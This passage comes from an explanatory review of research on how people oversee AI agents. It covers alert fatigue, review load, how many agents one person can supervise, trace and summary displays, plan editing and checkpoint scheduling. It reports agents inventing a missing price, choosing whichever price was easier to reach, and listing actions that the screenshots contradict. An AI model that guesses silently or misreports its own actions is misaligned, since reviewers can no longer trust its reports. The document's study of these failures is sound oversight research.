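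The evidence is weaker than it looks because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and didn't test the effect of adding reminders, so those who got more reminders may have got less useful ones. The study also measured whether clinicians accepted reminders, not whether their decisions were right, and dismissing a pointless reminder is the right decision. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which simple overload doesn't explain.

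The findings also only partly fit Turan's formula, in which reliability depends on the total number of reviews. These clinicians seem to have responded to how many reminders came at once and how many were repeats. The study used yearly workloads, so it can't show whether people became less careful by the end of a day. But it suggests that an agent that asks twenty times for permission to run the same test is worse than one that asks twenty different questions.

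More recent research mostly agrees that alerts are a burden. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. Some of that study's data were self-reported and collected at one point in time. According to the review, proposed remedies, such as ranking alerts by severity or suppressing those a doctor always ignores, have been tried only at single sites. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, also a review, 30 of 48 studies on alerts reported negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Staff sometimes switched alarms off on purpose.

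People who ignore alerts don't necessarily feel tired of them. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, said that staff didn't rely on the system's poor alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved". A deployer that asks overseers whether they feel overwhelmed could get a reassuring answer from people who have stopped looking at the alerts. Another comment in the study was that doctors would like a single alert when all the blood tests they ordered are back. This is another reason for agents to present a finished batch of work at once.

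### Code review at twice the load

Software companies face the same problem when agents write code faster than people can read it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. Ten months later, the company had nearly reached that goal. By then, proposed changes had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

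The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The table converts these shares into numbers of changes, starting from 100.

| What people did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review the change | 11 | 99 |
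| Total changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, mostly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that each reviewer can carefully check only a fixed number of changes, although someone can read a change closely and have nothing to say.

The company filled the gap with automated review, which rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss undiscovered defects and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have caught errors that people would otherwise have caught. The study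 therefore shows that each change got less human attention as the workload grew, but it doesn't show that the software became less safe.

It also shows that people's attention didn't fall evenly across changes. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others from the first human review to completion and received slightly more comments from people, even though they went through no more rounds of revision. He and his colleagues interpret the delay as a bottleneck. They recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more. The company in the study was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on it, so other companies may have more time to prepare.

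### How many agents one person can supervise

A person who supervises several agents has to divide the same attention among them. Robotics researchers have a simple estimate of how many machines one operator can handle, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based it on how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and how long the operator then needs to deal with it:

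number of robots = (unattended time ÷ attention time) + 1.

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's time, one person can oversee an estimated 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 agents, because the other four can work while the person deals with one.

The estimate assumes that the agents are alike and take turns needing the person. It also assumes that the person switches between agents instantly and never needs a break, because five agents keep them busy all the time. Real agents don't always take turns. If each of the five independently needs the person a fifth of the time, two or more will need the person at once about 26% of the time, and at least one will have to wait.

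Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated one person controlling several unmanned aircraft. When they included waiting times, the number of aircraft they predicted one person could control fell by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from the operator losing track of the situation. Even when the system was highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions, the number fell by 36%. If the same reductions applied to the five agents in the example, one person could supervise about three, or fewer than two in the worst case.

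Measured limits on how many robots a person can direct vary with the task. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* studied people who directed simulated robots in a search. Adding robots helped less after about 8, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that puts the limit at 8 to 12. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) estimated the limit at 2.3 for robots that could plan for themselves and 1.7 for robots that could not.

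When machines rarely need help, estimates of how many one person can supervise become hard to believe. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot learning a task with a disk worked for 2,472 seconds and needed 21 seconds of help. By that ratio, one person could supervise more than 100 such robots. The paper considers only ten, which would keep the operator busy 8.5% of the time on average, and it warns that averages don't limit how many robots call for help at once or how long they wait.

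For AI agents, the bigger problem is that the formula takes the attention time as given. If the person in the example glances at each agent's work for one minute instead of reading it for five, the estimate rises from 5 agents to 21, even though the person checks much less. Unattended time is just as misleading when an agent can produce a silent defect, because the agent may seem to work well for hours after it has gone wrong. The formula estimates how many agents a person can keep busy, which may be many more than they can check.

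Reviewers also tire sooner when they oversee several agents. If each agent sends ten prompts an hour, a reviewer who can check 25 prompts before starting to tire will reach that point after two and a half hours with one agent, but after half an hour with five.

### Measuring the fatigue curve

Results from the model, the clinics and the software company all suggest that attention per alert falls as alerts increase, but they don't show how many alerts would be too many for someone overseeing an agent. Finding that limit would require measuring a fatigue curve in people who review real agent actions, which Turan proposes as the next step.

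Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to see, say, 10, 50 or 200 actions a day, of which 0.5%, 5% or 20% are dangerous. Varying the number of actions and the share that are dangerous separately would show whether reviewers miss more because they are tired or because they have stopped expecting to find anything. Each reviewer should get dangerous actions both early and late in a session. The study would also have to record how many harmless actions reviewers refuse, and several people should agree beforehand on which actions are dangerous.

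The realistic case, in which dangerous actions are rare, takes the most reviews to test. If 0.5% of actions are dangerous, a study needs 40,000 reviews to include 200 dangerous actions, for example from 400 people who review 100 actions each. A company whose staff already review agents all day could collect that many reviews by planting simulated dangers in their normal work.

A deployer can measure its filter with much less effort by giving a rested employee a random sample of the actions the filter let through and asking which ones someone should have stopped. If the employee reliably recognises dangerous actions and finds none in 1,000, the rate of dangerous actions among those let through is probably below 0.3%, though that could still mean 300 in 100,000.

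## Whether better displays help people find errors

A reviewer who gets only a few well-chosen alerts still has to see what is wrong in each one. Most agents offer an action trace for this purpose, but few people want to read a long one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies on whether a clearer display would help. All three used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described earlier, and each had twelve participants from a large technology firm who already knew something about agents.

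### The price of an aquarium pass

In the first study, participants used the standard trace while running three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, save all the tuna appetiser recipes from a cookery site to a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the participants and agent together failed 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

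The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and planned four visits a year. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

An example with invented prices shows why such an error is easy to miss. Suppose the passes cost $300, the two adult tickets cost $40 each, the older child's ticket costs $28 and the toddler gets in free. Four visits would cost $432, so the passes would save $132. If the agent guesses $20 for the older child's ticket, it reports a saving of $100. The guessed price is the only mistake, so someone who checks the arithmetic will find it correct, and the plan to look up the prices, multiply and subtract will also make sense.

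The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the aquarium's price. Two participants noticed, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. At a children's museum in the same city, the agent assumed that the user did live in Washington. It apparently took whichever price was easier to reach, since the museum listed all its prices on one page while the aquarium's site had a box for residents to tick.

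Some participants saw a problem and carried on. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. The one failed pizza order went wrong because the participant believed a trace showing that the agent had added three items to the cart, when the cart contained only two.

### Three summaries

Participants found the standard trace long and repetitive, so for the second study the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand, each with links to marked-up screenshots. Participants used the summaries to judge whether the answer from a finished run was correct.

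| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers recognised | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | A short written justification, with phrases that link to the evidence | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

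The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 wrong answers, so chance could explain much of the gap. Each display also had its own set of tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

The specification probably did well partly because it showed people choices they would not have thought to look for, such as "assumes no guests" in a question about museum membership. Its slight inconvenience may also have helped. Some participants found it disconnected from what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Participants liked the full trace least of the four displays, but those who also ranked the displays by how well they helped with checking put it first.

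### Faster and surer, but hardly more accurate

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The display listed the agent's assumptions below the requirements. Clicking any item took the reader to the relevant line of the trace and the relevant part of a screenshot.

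Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the standard display and four with the new one. Half of the runs had ended in a wrong answer. Participants had about five minutes to judge each answer and could search the web.

| | Standard display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
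| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 | −0.23 |

Hedges' *g* expresses a difference between two averages as a multiple of the usual spread in the results:

*g* = *J* × (new average − old average) ÷ standard deviation,

where *J* is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. For the time taken to recognise a wrong answer, the difference is −41 seconds and the standard deviation is about 62 seconds, which gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These labels don't show whether an effect matters in practice. Saving 41 seconds is pleasant on one task and valuable on a hundred.

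The accuracy figure is less encouraging than it looks, because the new display slightly reduced false alarms but did not help participants catch more errors. The study's averages for each type of answer imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole improvement came from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the standard display and none with the new one.

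The change in confidence is also worrying because it could make missed errors harder to find. With the standard display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure of themselves than people who accepted a right one, but with the new display the two groups were about equally sure. An employer who asked a colleague to recheck every low-confidence approval would have found some of the missed errors with the standard display, but would probably find fewer with the new one.

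The study had only twelve people, so it can't show that the display fails to improve accuracy. Its 95% confidence interval for the accuracy effect runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which includes both a moderate harm and a large benefit. The interval for the gain in speed extends slightly past zero, so there may be no true gain. The speed result also covers only the errors people found, which may have differed between displays. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 65%, a study would need about 300 wrong answers per display, or 150 people who each judged two wrong answers with each display.

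Many participants redid the task themselves in a browser, which could have reduced the differences between displays. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life, so outside the laboratory the displays might matter more, and the error rate would probably be higher.

### Why a sensible process misleads

People who accepted a wrong answer in the second study often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Judging the process can help, since an agent with an absurd plan is likely to fail, and participants did catch some errors by noticing a missing step. But an agent can still make mistakes in carrying out a sensible plan.

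In the earlier Boston hotel example, a flowchart might show the steps "read request, search hotels, check date, book room". Those steps are all correct, but the agent used the wrong date in one of them, and the flowchart doesn't show the date. The full trace does contain "5 April", but perhaps on line 23 of 40, among irrelevant page requests and button clicks.

A specification could say "assumes 4/5 means 5 April", which the customer would probably notice. But to list that assumption, somebody has to realise that the agent made a choice. In these studies, the researchers wrote the assumptions by hand. In a real product, a model would have to write them, and a model that had confidently misread the date might not list its reading as an assumption.

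The ticks have a similar weakness. The researchers designed them to follow the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. The office manager might see a tick beside "contracts left alone" because the agent had not recognised the leases as contracts. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that such ticks contributed to the extra confidence.

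An agent can also misreport what it did. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed eight people supervising several commercial agents. The most common error was a mismatch between the listed action and the screenshot. In one case, the list showed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A summary based on the list would repeat the wrong date.

Even accurate evidence can narrow what people check. A participant in the Microsoft studies complained about citations that "we can only validate by the path they go through". If the agent used one poor source, a reader who follows the citation sees that source and not a better one. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as sums, and miss errors elsewhere. They wanted displays to include what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and in the aquarium example the most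 useful line would have been "child's ticket price not found".

### Letting people edit the plan

The participants in the second and third studies reviewed finished work. It might be easier to correct an agent before it acts, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this idea with 248 people recruited online. An agent based on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The six tasks included exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan.

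One group of participants could edit the plan, and a second could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent proposed it. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Three of the original plans had flaws. The table gives the share of participants whose task ended correctly.

| What the person could change | Currency (flawed plan) | Alarm (good plan) | Trip (good plan, bad choice later) | All six tasks |
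|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 95% | 6% | 54% |
| Actions only | 0% | 89% | 23% | 53% |
| Plan only | 10% | 75% | 3% | 47% |
| Both | 13% | 82% | 22% | 56% |

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. Although the tutorial had explained the one-action limit, only about one in eight people who could edit the plan ended up with both transactions.

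People mostly trusted the flawed plans. Depending on the plan, 79% to 97% of participants who could not edit expected a flawed plan to work. Those who could edit were no better at judging plans overall, although He et al. had predicted that editing would make people more critical, as debugging does. One participant said they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

On average, editing also lowered the quality of all three good plans, and it significantly reduced success in the alarm task. People invited to edit a plan may assume that something needs changing, though the study didn't test that explanation.

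Checking individual actions helped most when the error was in an action. In the trip task, the plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could correct the choice, success rose from about 5% to 23%. He et al. conclude that involving people in execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning. That seems plausible, but across all six tasks, the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Involvement also increased people's mental workload.

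The results may be too pessimistic about plans in current products. The worst flaw came from an unusual formatting rule, participants weren't risking their own money, and they couldn't go back to the plan after the agent started work. A user who knows that the leases are in the old folders has a better chance of improving a plan than a participant given a made-up currency order.

### Checks along the way

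A person who reviews an agent's work only at the end may find that an early mistake has spoiled everything after it. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Zhou and colleagues designed an algorithm that decides when the agent should pause for a check. It uses the chance that each step is right, the time a person needs to check work and diagnose errors, and the time the agent needs to redo work. It works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the shortest expected total time.

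The benefit of checking an agent's work partway through depends on where the error occurs. Suppose a job has twelve steps of ten seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. A check at the end means redoing eleven steps, which takes 110 seconds, while a check after step 4 means redoing three, which takes 30. If the mistake comes at step 11, the check after step 4 only adds time.

In an experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents with and without intermediate checks. The checks reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The time saved came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Time hardly changed for errors in the middle and rose by 4.5% for late ones.

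This is good evidence that finding an early error sooner saves time, but it doesn't show that people find more errors. After a successful check, the algorithm treats all the earlier steps as correct, which relies on the person checking to recognise any mistake. If people miss nearly half of the errors, as in the Microsoft study, some of those steps will be wrong. Participants also met an error in six of their seven trials, so they had good reason to look for one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that real systems should add compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, because time is a poor measure of the harm done by permanently deleting a file.

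Developers seem to like checks at sensible points. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Of these, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another 2 wanted this only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Milestone checks do not remove that worry, because subtle bugs can pass those reviews too.

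Hedwig is a coding agent that uses a developer's past decisions to learn when to ask for approval. Approvals make it ask less often about similar changes, and refusals make it ask more often. Its creators tested it on 11 changes to a small program, using invented histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. Another AI model judged that the cautious developer would want to review 4 of the changes. Hedwig asked about all 4, plus 2 others. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about 2 of the 4. For the permissive developer, who needed no questions, Hedwig asked 4 questions and Claude Code asked none.

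No people took part in this test, and the researchers ran each condition only once. Like any system that learns from approvals, Hedwig may also treat hurried approvals as careful ones. It accounts for how carefully the developer reviews, which may help, but Shukla and colleagues have not yet tested it with users.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Asking the office manager to name the folders to keep before seeing the deletion list, as suggested earlier, is an example of a cognitive forcing function. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that these functions can reduce over-reliance on AI advice when people make decisions, but they did not study people supervising an agent through a series of actions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest adding cognitive forcing functions to displays of agents' work but did not test the idea.

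For the aquarium passes, a parent might first list child tickets, resident discounts and weekend prices. Some participants in the Microsoft studies already did something similar when they compared the agent's path with the one they would have taken. This method can't help people who don't know what matters, and most users would find it tiresome for small tasks such as ordering a pizza.

### People and AI on single answers

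Far more experiments have tested how people use AI predictions than how they supervise agents. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, the AI gave some input and a person made the final decision, usually a choice from a fixed set of options.

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. This agrees with the Microsoft result that a better account of the agent's work improved accuracy only slightly, although explaining one prediction is much simpler than summarising forty actions.

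Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. People and AI together beat either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments found both patterns using the same design for two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

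The same may be true of people who supervise agents, though they often have private knowledge that no participant in a bird-classification study has.

The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers, with only small human checks on the agents' work. The results were similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because few studies tested the AI by itself.

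Gains over people working alone were larger in studies that used explanations. This doesn't necessarily mean explanations help people catch errors. If an AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people accept all its answers more readily will raise their average score, even though they also accept more of its mistakes. Studies that divided the work between person and AI also had better results. Both findings are exploratory, since these studies may also have differed in other ways.

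Averages of this kind are an imperfect guide to oversight because they usually don't weight errors by harm. If a reviewer wrongly refuses ten harmless actions but stops the agent from deleting the leases, the reviewer has made ten mistakes where the agent alone would have made one. The company would still prefer to have the reviewer.
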